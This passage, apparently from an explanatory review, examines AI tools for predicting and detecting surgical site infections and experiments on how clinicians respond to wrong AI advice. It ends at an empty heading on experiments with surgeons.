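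According to Van der Meijden's slides, hospitals will not use PERISCOPE for groups in which its AUROC is 0.70 or lower. She chose that benchmark because it was the average for existing infection models. The rule would sensibly exclude emergency surgery in Leiden. But an AUROC above 0.70 does not guarantee that the predicted percentages are right or that few infected patients fall below the cut-off. The rule also can't protect groups that nobody tested, and the researchers could not test the model by ethnicity or income because the hospitals had no data on either.

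### One forecast, made before the infection appears

PERISCOPE makes a single forecast within an hour of the end of surgery, so it can't take account of a rising CRP or a fast pulse on day four. Van der Meijden and colleagues say they chose this design because they wanted a prediction that was available at once, and because the hospitals measured patients too irregularly after surgery for a running forecast. They suggest that a later version could update its forecast.

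This matters because the forecast is meant to guide more than the first night's care. The team writes that negligible risk after a supposedly high-risk operation "may suggest an earlier discharge". In 2022, the Surgical Infection Society's *AI Tool Predicts Surgical Infections, but Is Highly Site Specific* quoted van der Meijden as hoping that low-risk patients could go home sooner. Universiteit Leiden's *AI model predicts risk of infection in postoperative patients* (2025) announced that the Leiden hospital would adopt the model as a standard tool.

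The 2025 slides list actions that the developers worked out with doctors. After gastrointestinal surgery, high-risk patients have blood tests for infection on day three, and doctors "consider same-day discharge" for low-risk patients. High-risk orthopaedic patients send in photographs of their wounds on day five. Staff inspect the wounds of all high-risk patients every day.

These are reasonable ways to direct attention to the patients who need it most, but they also mean the forecast can affect how much evidence a doctor later has. In the invented case, the surgeon ignored a rising CRP. If a hospital reserved the day-three blood test for high-risk patients, or sent a low-risk patient home on the day of surgery, the surgeon might have no CRP result and could miss the infection without disregarding any sign. The slides do not suggest withdrawing routine tests from low-risk patients, but a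 hospital that adopts the tool to save time will be tempted to do so.

The display shows continuously updated blood tests and vital signs beside the forecast. This could help, because a doctor who opens it on day four will see the new evidence. But the doctor might assume that the percentage has been updated too.

### PERISCOPE against 51 surgeons

A model that misses one infection in four may still be worth following if surgeons miss more. To find out whether they do, the Leiden team asked surgeons to estimate each patient's risk of infection right after the operation, and compared these estimates with PERISCOPE's predictions. According to the registration reproduced by Syfrah (2023), the study ran at a single hospital from February to August 2023. Surgeons filled in a five-question form that also asked how certain they were.

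Van der Meijden reports that 51 surgeons and surgeons in training made 544 predictions. Overall, the model and the clinicians ranked patients by risk about equally well, but the model's percentages were better calibrated. The model also ranked patients better when clinicians were unsure of their answer (AUROC 0.80 versus 0.68) and when the clinicians were trainees (0.77 versus 0.73).

These subgroups are small. If patients in the study became infected at Leiden's usual rate of about 14%, the study had about 75 infections in total, and each subgroup had only a fraction of them. With 20 infections among 120 predictions, for example, an AUROC of 0.70 is uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction, so the trainees' shortfall of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The gap for unsure clinicians is more persuasive, although clinicians are bound to look worse when compared only on the cases they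 found hard.

The study conditions probably made the surgeons' estimates somewhat better than usual. The surgeons told van der Meijden that they made a thorough assessment before each estimate, which they may not do on a normal day. The study also excluded operations before 8 a.m. or after 5 p.m. Many emergencies happen at night, so the results provide little evidence about the patients for whom PERISCOPE was weakest.

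The study compared surgeons alone with the model alone at the end of the operation. It did not test what happens when a surgeon sees the forecast, or whether the forecast is still useful on day four. So even if the model had clearly outperformed the surgeons, the study would not have shown that surgeons should defer to it. Van der Meijden names testing "doctor + the algorithm" as the next step.

### How well surgeons predict complications in general

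Researchers have studied surgeons' predictions for decades. Yang, Mullan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, reviewed 34 studies with 33,657 patients. Gestalt is a surgeon's overall judgement, made without a risk calculator. Most of the studies concern death or complications of any kind, so they are only indirect evidence of how well surgeons predict infection.

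Surgeons were fairly good at predicting which patients would die within about a month, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.90. Their AUROCs for complications in general were lower, from 0.64 to 0.78. Yang and colleagues suggest that complications are harder to predict because surgeons have to consider so many different ones. In support, they cite a study in which surgeons were much more accurate when asked about a specific complication.

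Scoring tools ranked patients better than surgeons did in five of the seven studies that compared the two on complications, and worse in the other two. The review reports that none of these differences was statistically significant, which is surprising for one study. Surgeons in that study scored 0.70 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.78) and the American College of Surgeons' calculator scored 0.83 (0.80 to 0.85), so the intervals listed in the review do not overlap. Overall, good calculators seem to be somewhat better than surgeons, and poor ones worse.

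In five studies, researchers built models that combined the surgeon's estimate with the tool's. Every combined model ranked patients better than the tool alone, by 0.04 on average, and the average advantage over surgeons was 0.07. Surgeons evidently know something that is missing from the data, which is an argument against letting the software make the decision, even where it predicts better than they do.

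Evidence on whether experience improves surgeons' predictions is mixed. Consultants outperformed trainees in three of the four studies that reported AUROCs for both, but in the fourth the most junior doctors did best. Surgeons in that fourth study also received feedback on how their first set of patients had fared, and their AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.90 on the next set. Surgeons who rarely hear what happened to the patients they judged low risk miss the chance to learn this way.

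In one study in the review, surgeons predicted complications less accurately before urgent operations (AUROC 0.65) than before planned ones (AUROC 0.71). PERISCOPE was also weak in emergencies, so both the surgeon's prediction and the model's may be less reliable for emergency patients.

### What surgeons did when they saw a forecast

Research on MySurgeryRisk, an earlier system from the University of Florida, comes closer to testing the surgeon and the model together. The system predicts eight complications and death from data recorded before surgery. Ren, Loftus and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, trained it on 52,117 operations and ran it prospectively on 22,300 new ones. The best version had an AUROC of 0.78 for wound complications and 0.86 for sepsis, slightly lower than in development. Nobody had tested it at another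 hospital.

In 100 cases, surgeons made a prediction, looked at the model's, and then made another. Their AUROCs were:

| Outcome | Surgeons before | Model | Surgeons after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wound complications | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Blood clots in the veins | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| More than 48 hours in intensive care | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The surgeons hardly changed their predictions after seeing the model's. The figures from before and after are so similar that many surgeons probably left their first answers unchanged. They had no need to change their predictions of wound complications, which were already as good as the model's. But the model was far better than they were at predicting blood clots, so their underreliance on it made those predictions less accurate than they could have been.

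Surgeons appeared better than the model at predicting a long stay in intensive care, though the difference could be due to chance. This matters for triage because, as Ren and colleagues note, underestimating a patient's risk may lead to undertriage, in which a high-risk patient goes to a general ward instead of intensive care. On this evidence, a ward would gain nothing by replacing the surgeon's judgement with the model's.

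In one study in Yang and colleagues' review, a tool's predictions influenced surgeons more. Four surgeons read 150 written cases and estimated the risk of death, then saw the predictions of a tool called POTTER. Their estimates improved but remained less accurate than the tool's. These surgeons also seem to have given the tool's predictions too little weight.

The Florida study does not show that surgeons are immune to overreliance. With only 100 cases, it would have included perhaps nine patients with sepsis. The surgeons were also making predictions for researchers, after committing to an answer of their own. A surgeon who sees "low risk" in the middle of a long ward round, before thinking about the patient, may be easier to sway.

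### When a surgeon can reasonably follow the forecast

The case for following PERISCOPE is strongest at the end of a planned operation, at a hospital that has retrained the model on its own patients. The forecast is then as good as the average surgeon's, better calibrated, and based on almost everything in the record. A surgeon who feels unsure has particular reason to give it weight. If the forecast is used to decide who gets an extra wound inspection, a wrong one does limited harm, because nurses and doctors will still see the patient.

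Surgeons should give the model's forecast less weight if they have relevant information that the model lacks. The inputs in van der Meijden's slides include body temperature and the length of the operation, but not whether bowel contents spilled into the abdomen or the surgeon had to redo a join. A surgeon who saw either has good grounds for overruling a forecast of low risk that same day.

How easily new signs should outweigh the label depends on how often unflagged patients at that hospital become infected. Suppose a surgeon would order a scan at a 10% risk of infection. At Hospital A, 5.2% of unflagged patients became infected, so a sign with a likelihood ratio of 2 would bring the risk to 10%. The invented patient's fast pulse and rising CRP, which have a combined ratio of 8, would raise it to 30%. At Hospital C, where only 0.8% of unflagged patients became infected, the same two signs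 would raise the risk to 6%.

That doesn't mean a surgeon at Hospital C should wait, because the 0.8% is an average over all unflagged patients. Many of them had low-risk orthopaedic operations, and a woman who has had part of her bowel removed is unlikely to be typical of them. PERISCOPE's percentage for her is a better starting point. If it was 4%, she would fall just below Hospital C's cut-off and count as low risk, but with those two signs on day four, her risk would be 25%.

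## Tools that detect infection in notes and wound photographs

A forecast made at the end of an operation cannot account for what happens to the patient afterwards. Other tools look for signs of an infection that has already started, mostly in clinicians' notes or in photographs that patients send from home. To build or test such a tool, researchers need to know which past patients had an infection, but they have no agreed way to decide.

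### How wrong labels distort a tool's accuracy

Van der Meijden and colleagues reviewed 147 studies and counted 75 methods and definitions for identifying postoperative infections. About a quarter of these require treatment with antibiotics or surgery, while nearly two-thirds accept a recorded diagnosis or clinical signs alone. A patient with a mildly infected wound that heals untreated therefore counts as infected in some studies but not in others. Four of the 116 prediction studies did not report how infection was identified.

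The review also covers 31 studies of automated surveillance, in which software identifies who had an infection and nobody checks the results. Nearly all compared the software with people reading the charts. Sensitivity ranged from 79% to 96%, so at worst the software missed about one infection in five. PPV ranged from 31% to 76%, so at worst more than two-thirds of the patients it flagged had no infection.

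Some of those false alarms may have been real infections that the chart reviewer missed. Reviewers make mistakes and disagree with each other, and laboratory cultures don't always show whether a wound is infected. *Scalable and objective wound infection screening from clinical images using deep learning* notes that a culture can be positive when bacteria are living on the wound without infecting it.

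Wrong labels distort both training and testing. If a hospital's records omit infections that family doctors treated, a model trained on them learns that a red, weeping wound in a patient at home is usually not infected. To see the effect on testing, consider the hypothetical tool from earlier, which flags 75 of 100 infected patients and 225 of 900 uninfected ones. Suppose the hospital tests it against a registry that lists only 60 of the 100 infections, mainly the serious ones, and the tool flags 54 of those 60 and 21 of the other 40.

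| | True value | Value measured against the registry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed infections | 25 | 6 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 90% |
| PPV | 25% | 18% |
| NPV | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The tool seems to find a larger share of infections than it does, because 19 of the 25 it misses are not in the registry. Its flags seem less accurate than they are, because 21 correct ones count as false. A surgeon who trusted the measured NPV would put an unflagged patient's risk of infection at about 1 in 117, when it is really 1 in 28. The share of infections missing from the registry, 40%, is near the low end of the range that van der Meijden and colleagues report.

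### A language model that reads the notes

Large language models can search notes for descriptions of infection without needing thousands of labelled examples. Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, tested this on 5,299 Stanford operations from 2023. Infection-prevention staff had already used the CDC rules to identify 146 SSIs among them. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the name of each operation and access to the patient's notes. They asked it whether the notes met the criteria for a superficial, deep or organ/space infection, and why.

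The model flagged all 146 infections, along with 1,576 operations that did not lead to infection. Its positive predictive value was 8.48%, so staff would have to check about 12 flags to find each true case. Its negative predictive value was 100%.

The team reviewed a random sample of 50 false alarms and found three common causes. One was seroma, a collection of uninfected fluid under a wound. Another was ordinary discharge from a wound or drain, which the model treated as a sign of infection even when the notes described it as bloody or watery. The third was surgery to treat an existing infection, such as an infected spinal disc, which the model misclassified as a result of the operation.

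A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Telling a model to ignore such phrases would be risky, though, because a doctor may also write "fluid collection" about an undrained abscess.

The NPV of 100% needs careful interpretation because only 2.8% of the operations led to an SSI, so a tool that never flagged anyone would have had an NPV of 97.2%. The model's detection of all 146 infections is more informative. As a rule of thumb, if a tool misses none of *n* infections, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, which here is about 2%, or 20 in every 1,000 infections.

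That calculation also holds only if there were just 146 infections to find. Stanford already uses a filter called Bugsy to pick out possible infections for staff to review. If the 146 came from charts that Bugsy had selected, any infection that both Bugsy and the language model missed would count as a correct negative. It is safest to conclude only that the model missed none of the infections Stanford already knew about. Miranti and colleagues put the reduction in manual screening at 66%, but acknowledge that this may be too high for a hospital that already has such a filter.

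Two infection-prevention specialists who worked with the tool called it an "extra set of eyes" and said it made them more confident that "a no is really a no". That confidence seems justified for counting infections at Stanford, but it would be misplaced on a ward, because the model had only the notes and no blood tests or scans. If a surgeon has not noticed that a patient is getting worse, the notes will not mention it, and a model that relies on them is likely to miss it too, which makes it less useful as a second opinion.

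The same Stanford group had earlier tested a ChatGPT model on bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes in large veins). When the group added clinical details that had been missing, the model's sensitivity rose from 80% to 90% and its specificity from 35% to 75%.

### Why a good count can be a poor guide to whom to examine

Chakraborty, Tarczy-Hornoch and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Identification of Surgical Site Infections From Electronic Medical Records*, used far more of the record. Their data covered 29,980 operations at two University of Washington hospitals, and 1,206 of the operations led to an SSI. The language model Llama 3 condensed each note into a summary of up to 100 words about infection and antibiotics. A neural network then combined the summaries, in date order, with temperatures, white cell counts and records of treatment.

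At a threshold where the tool found 90% of infections, its precision, or PPV, was 0.38. Staff would therefore read 2.6 charts for each infection found, compared with 33 if they read every chart.

This looks much better than Stanford's 12 flags per infection, but the Washington team excluded patients who already had an infection at the time of surgery, which removes one of the main causes of Stanford's false alarms. They also accepted missing one infection in ten, or about 24 in their test set of 5,996 operations. This is a minor problem for counting infections, because a hospital that knows its software finds 90% of them can divide the number found by 0.9. The correction gives a better infection rate but doesn't identify the patients whose infections were missed.

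A bigger obstacle to using this network on a ward is that it draws on records from up to 90 days after surgery, including whether the patient had another operation, whether a radiologist placed a drain, and whether doctors ordered cultures or prescribed antibiotics. These are excellent clues afterwards, because most of them show that somebody had already suspected or treated an infection, but the invented patient had none of them on day four. The network did track temperature and white cell counts day by day, but not the pulse and CRP that should have worried her surgeon. Chakraborty and colleagues say they built it to identify past infections, not to predict new ones.

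The network also uses missing measurements as evidence that a patient is uninfected. Uninfected patients tend to have fewer blood tests, so the researchers filled the gaps with zeros and let the network learn this association. That works well in a finished record, but on a ward it could become circular. If a surgeon ordered no tests, the patient could get a low score, which would then seem to justify the lack of tests.

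Automated Surveillance of Postoperative Infection (ASPIN) is a set of statistical models that Colborn and colleagues developed to count infections after surgery. *Before Sepsis Strikes* reports that the group's models had AUROCs above 0.91, sensitivities above 87% and specificities above 81% in a study of 30,639 operations at five hospitals. The group then used ASPIN to estimate infection outcomes, adjusted for patients' underlying risk. Marlin reports in *From Manual to Machine Learning for Post-operative Infection Surveillance* that the results were similar to those from the American College of Surgeons' quality programme (NSQIP), whose staff read the charts. Colborn and colleagues suggest that ASPIN could supplement or replace this chart review, as long as hospitals keep checking it for drift, a loss of accuracy as patients and practice change.

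The software and the chart readers can reach similar totals while picking different patients. If the software misses ten infected patients and wrongly counts ten others, the total is still right. Such a total is good enough for following trends, judging prevention measures and comparing hospitals, the uses that *Automated surveillance for surgical site infections (SSI) in hospitals and surveillance networks* describes for a French national programme. When the software is used to decide whom to examine, the errors do not cancel out, because an unnecessary scan for one patient does not help another whose abscess the software has missed.

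### Photographs sent from home

Tools that assess wound photographs are meant to help decide whom to examine, so the infections they miss matter more. In the largest study here, *Imaging Based Surgical Site Infection Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Muaddi, Lee and colleagues at Mayo Clinic collected 20,902 images that 6,060 patients had sent through an online portal within 30 days of surgery. Of these patients, 386 had a confirmed surgical site infection. One model checks whether an image shows a surgical wound, and a second looks for infection in the images that do. Mayo Clinic's *AI-powered imaging tool enhances detection of surgical site infections* (2025) gives an AUROC of 0.81 for infection.

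The best infection model had a recall (sensitivity) of 0.60, so it missed 40% of the images labelled as infected. When the researchers ran both stages together on the natural mix of images, precision was 0.43, so more than half of the flags were false.

It is unclear how many infections the combined system misses. Its F1 score, an average of precision and recall, was 0.60. With a precision of 0.43, that implies a recall close to 1, which is hard to reconcile with a second stage that finds only 60% of infections. The team may have used a lower threshold for the combined system. A hospital would need to know the system's recall before using it to decide which photographs can wait.

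The labels may explain some of the misses. They come from NSQIP, which records whether a patient developed an infection within 30 days, not whether the wound looked infected in a given photograph. If each photograph is labeled with the patient's eventual outcome, one showing a healthy-looking wound on day three counts as infected when pus appears on day ten. The labels also cover only superficial and deep infections, so a "low risk" result for the invented patient's photograph would give no information about the abscess inside her abdomen.

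McLean and colleagues developed a network that uses patients' answers about symptoms as well as photographs. They enrolled 423 patients at two Scottish hospitals, and 319 of them sent 1,545 responses. Clinicians diagnosed an SSI within 48 hours of 57 of these responses. In the data used to develop it, the network was about as accurate as the clinicians who assessed the same responses remotely (AUROC 0.76 versus 0.78). In a second group of patients, it was less accurate than the clinicians (0.83 versus 0.92).

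The researchers then simulated three ways of handling the responses:

| Who assesses the responses | Infections classed as low risk (of 57) | NPV | Patients asked to attend | Staff hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians alone | 18 | 98.7% | 197 | 51.5 |
| Software first, then clinicians | 26 | 98.2% | 115 | 9.1 |
| Software alone | 17 | 98.7% | 272 | 0 |

McLean and colleagues conclude that software can save over 80% of staff time without compromising diagnostic accuracy. The negative predictive values (NPVs) support this, but they are a weak test, since classing every response as low risk would give an NPV of 96.3%. Using software first and then clinicians missed more infections than clinicians alone, 26 of the 57 compared with 18. The combined system catches an infection only if both the software and the clinicians flag it. The software screened out 17 infections, and the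 clinicians would have dismissed another nine of the remaining 40.

With so few infections, the increase from 18 to 26 could be partly due to chance. Many patients also sent several responses, so the system could catch a missed infection in a later one. Even so, a service that adopted the combined system to save time should expect to miss more infections in each round of responses.

The reference diagnoses probably favour the clinicians. Their remote assessments determined the advice patients received, and patients chose whether to see a doctor. Patients told that their risk was low had less reason to go. If a doctor diagnosed the infection four days later, the original response would count as uninfected and the clinicians' reassurance as correct.

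McLean and colleagues also treated an unanswered question about a symptom as if the patient did not have that symptom. They argue that a clinician would assume the same, but a feverish patient who gives up halfway through the form would then look healthier than one who completes it. A quarter of the patients sent nothing.

### When high accuracy means very little

General-purpose AI models can also assess wound photographs. For *SurgWound-Bench*, Xu, Tsilimigras and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 700 photographs of surgical wounds from social media and asked surgeons to rate the infection risk in each as low, medium or high. They then tested several models from 2024 and early 2025, along with their own system, WoundQwen, which they had trained on part of the collection.

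WoundQwen had the highest accuracy, at 83.2%, while GPT-4o scored 40.9% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 35.8%. The published results imply that the test included 137 rated images, of which 114 were low risk. A model that labeled every image low risk would also have scored 83.2%.

Of the 23 medium- or high-risk images, WoundQwen called about five low risk, GPT-4o about three and Gemini 2.0 Flash none. The general models had poor accuracy because they rated so many low-risk wounds too high. Gemini 2.0 Flash classed only 30 of the 114 low-risk images as low risk, which would make it useless for saving staff time. It was still the safest model in the test, but it looks like the worst if the models are compared only on accuracy.

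The numbers are too small to rank the models, and newer ones may do much better. The labels are also weak because they are surgeons' opinions of a picture, with no record of whether the patient had an infection. Xu and colleagues also used three AI models to decide how many surgeons would check each image. If all three models rated it low risk, only one surgeon checked it. Otherwise, two surgeons rated it independently. An infection that all three models missed therefore got less human checking, and any mistake by the single surgeon was treated as the correct answer in the test.

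### Image quality and skin tone

Photographs taken at home vary in lighting, angle and sharpness, and a model can fail when these change. When McLean and colleagues tested their photograph-only network on the second group of patients, its AUROC for infection fell from 0.84 to 0.67. That group had only eight images from around the time of a diagnosis, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The researchers had also manually removed images with no visible wound. Mayo's system automatically flags poor-quality images, which helps if someone then asks the patient for a better one.

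Better photographs can greatly improve infection detection. *Image-based surgical site infection algorithms to support home-based post-cesarean monitoring* (Alayande, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in rural Rwanda in which community health workers photographed caesarean wounds. At first they used a tablet camera without guidance, and the pictures needed extensive editing. The team later cropped the images automatically and designed a paper frame to place over the wound, printed with colours that let the software correct for lighting. The AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.86.

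The women in Rwanda had darker skin, on which infection can look different, and Alayande and colleagues do not expect their algorithm to work well everywhere. They are also testing thermal cameras, which measure heat and so do not depend on skin colour.

The Scottish and American tools have the opposite limitation. Only 15 of McLean and colleagues' 423 patients were Black, Asian or from another minority ethnic group, and 92.5% of patients in the Mayo study were white. Mayo Clinic reports comparable results by race and says it is running a separate analysis by skin tone on more than 100,000 images. If patients who did not identify as white had the same infection rate as white patients, the comparison by race included only about 29 of their infections, too few to rule out a substantial difference in results.

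More images will not solve the problem if the labels are biased. Yi, Tang and Jung (2026), in *Are superficial surgical site infections underrecognized in Black patients?*, compared matched Black and white patients in the NSQIP database. After open abdominal surgery, 2.5% of Black patients had a recorded superficial infection, compared with 3.6% of white patients. Rates of deep and organ/space infection did not differ significantly. Clinicians diagnose superficial infections largely by looking at the skin, and Yi and colleagues suggest they may be missing some on darker skin. Superficial infections might also be less common in Black patients, since matching cannot account for everything. If the true rates are equal, about three in ten superficial infections in Black patients after open abdominal surgery are missing from the database.

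Mayo's labels come from the same programme, so the model's results could look similar across racial groups even if it missed more infections in Black patients.

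## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong AI advice

Deliberately giving clinicians wrong AI advice about real patients would be unethical, so researchers measure the harm from such advice using written cases, stored images or simulated patients. The conclusions they can draw depend on which groups they compare.

Suppose 300 surgeons read the notes of the woman with the abscess, in three groups of 100. With no software, 70 order a scan. With a correct "high risk" label, 90 do, and with a wrong "low risk" label, 50 do. The wrong label therefore reduces the number of scans by 20. An experiment that compared only the two labels would find a difference of 40, but half of that comes from the correct label increasing scans.

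Other experiments have each clinician answer without AI and then with it, which shows who abandoned a correct answer. But a second look at a case can itself change the answer. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases twice in one day, so any improvement may not be due to the language model alone.

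### Physicians with training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

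Three assessors, who did not know which physicians had received flawed advice, scored the possible diagnoses each physician listed, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 percentage points.

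These averages appear to cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect the other three, the gap on the three cases with errors was about twice as large, or roughly 37 points for the leading diagnosis.

No group worked without AI, so the gap includes the loss of ChatGPT's help as well as the harm done by its errors. Everyone took the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. But 20 hours of training, including how to spot bad output, did not prevent the problem.

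Nurses are also vulnerable to wrong AI advice, which matters because they do much of the monitoring on a ward. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians from an online panel for *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026). Each participant judged 21 AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones.

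After every case, participants learned whether the AI had been right and gained or lost points accordingly, so they could see that it was wrong about half the time. Their trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the session. They trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. A survey in which clinicians say they are wary of a tool is therefore weak evidence that they will overrule it.

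### Whether experience protects

The best-known results on the effect of clinicians' experience come from a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

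| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. More experienced radiologists did better when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong. As in the Pakistani trial, comparing results with correct and wrong suggestions doesn't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of help from correct advice. Inexperienced radiologists would presumably have made more mistakes on their own too, so their larger drop in accuracy may partly reflect less skill at reading mammograms rather than more deference to the AI.

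Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem because their pathology experts had already made the same estimates without AI. They counted only the cases in which wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct answer, and found a rate of about 7%. They cite an earlier review with rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields. The rate is much lower than one might expect from Dratsch's figures, partly because it leaves out every case in which the expert would have been wrong without AI.

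Pathologists who were more experienced or more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. Time pressure did not make the overturned answers more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Advice can also do harm without fully replacing a clinician's own answer. Researchers measure partial influence as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

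Suppose a surgeon estimates a patient's risk of infection at 15%, sees an AI forecast of 4%, and settles on 9.5%. The estimate has moved 5.5 of the 11 percentage points toward the forecast, so the forecast's weight is 0.5. If the surgeon orders scans at a risk of 10% or more, this patient would no longer get one, even though the surgeon never believed the forecast. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the AI's figure had almost as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own first figure. They also cite a study in which general practitioners estimating cancer risk gave an AI's advice an average weight of 0.54.

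Averaging the clinician's and adviser's estimates can be sensible when the adviser is about as good as the clinician and has independent evidence. It makes less sense on day four after surgery if the forecast was made at the end of the operation. The surgeon's 15% may already reflect both the forecast and the new signs, so averaging could count the forecast twice.

Wrong advice from AI may be no more persuasive than wrong advice from a person. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

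### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Surgeons might learn to distrust a bad tool by watching what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

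The labels were meaningless, since both groups responded identically. In the first experiment the drug worked moderately well, and in the second it did nothing. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
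| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Physicians gave the drug more often to patients whom the AI had labelled as sensitive, and at the end they still thought it worked better in those patients. They rated the AI's reliability only in the first experiment, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5, above the neutral midpoint. Physicians who thought the AI more reliable did not follow its labels noticeably more than the others.

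The physicians did not learn partly because their own decisions produced misleading evidence. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 "low sensitivity" ones. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. A physician who only counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. To discover the error, the physician had to compare the recovery rates of treated patients in the two groups, which were both 70%.

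Errors in a tool for predicting infection could go unnoticed in a similar way. If surgeons order few scans for patients labeled "low risk", they will find few early abscesses in those patients, and the label will seem accurate until the infections become obvious.

That can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment the same share of patients recovered whether or not they were treated. Vinas and colleagues suggest that when physicians often give a drug and patients often recover, the two seem connected even if they are not. The physicians may also have misunderstood the scale. Their ratings for "high sensitivity" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70%, the share of treated patients who recovered, so some physicians may have reported that share instead of the difference the drug made. But 70% of treated "low sensitivity" patients also recovered, so this would not explain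 why physicians gave lower ratings for them.

The experiments probably exaggerate how blindly physicians would follow a label in practice. The physicians had no history to read and no one to examine. The label was all they knew about each patient, so it was reasonable to start by following it. The researchers also did not tell participants whether the AI had been validated, and they acknowledge that participants probably assumed it had.

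### Unsafe advice in simulated sepsis

Physicians did much better in the experiment that most closely resembled treating a severe infection. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) set up a mock intensive care ward with a mannequin, working monitors, paper charts and an experimenter who played the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each assessed six patients with sepsis (life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection).

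For each patient, physicians chose an hourly dose of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw the AI's recommended doses, could revise their choice, and said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The researchers had written the six recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because they called for far too much or too little of one or both treatments.

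Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or about 63 of 76. The 92% reported in the study's abstract also includes cases in which the physician let the recommendation stand but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Physicians did not stop the other 13 or so unsafe recommendations, and in about six of those cases they did not ask for help either.

The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. A physician could reasonably reject a dose that the researchers had classed as safe, because nobody knows the ideal doses in sepsis and the physicians' own first choices varied widely.

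Several features of the experiment made the bad advice easier to reject. The AI's doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the stopping rate. Physicians had already committed to their own doses, had no time pressure, and knew that nobody had tested the AI prospectively. Being asked whether to stop a treatment may also have prompted them to look for danger. A "low risk" label on a surgeon's screen does not look extreme, and the surgeon has none of these other prompts to question it.

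Advice could influence physicians even when they rejected it. They changed their own doses in 46% of all trials after seeing the AI's recommendation. They moved about the same fraction of the way from their first dose to the AI's whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, which would probably have caught many of the errors in a real hospital. Junior physicians asked for one in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%. But this safeguard depends on senior colleagues, who may be hard to reach at night.

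Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. After an unsafe recommendation, they looked at the AI's screen 37% more often than after a safe one, but they did not look more at the AI's explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. They seem to have recognised the danger from the doses alone. Physicians could not recognise a missed infection from the AI's output alone, because the evidence against a "low risk" label is in the chart.

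The experimenters also tested social pressure. In one of each physician's two unsafe scenarios, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind about stopping the AI. Only two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted the unsafe doses.

### Experiments with surgeons

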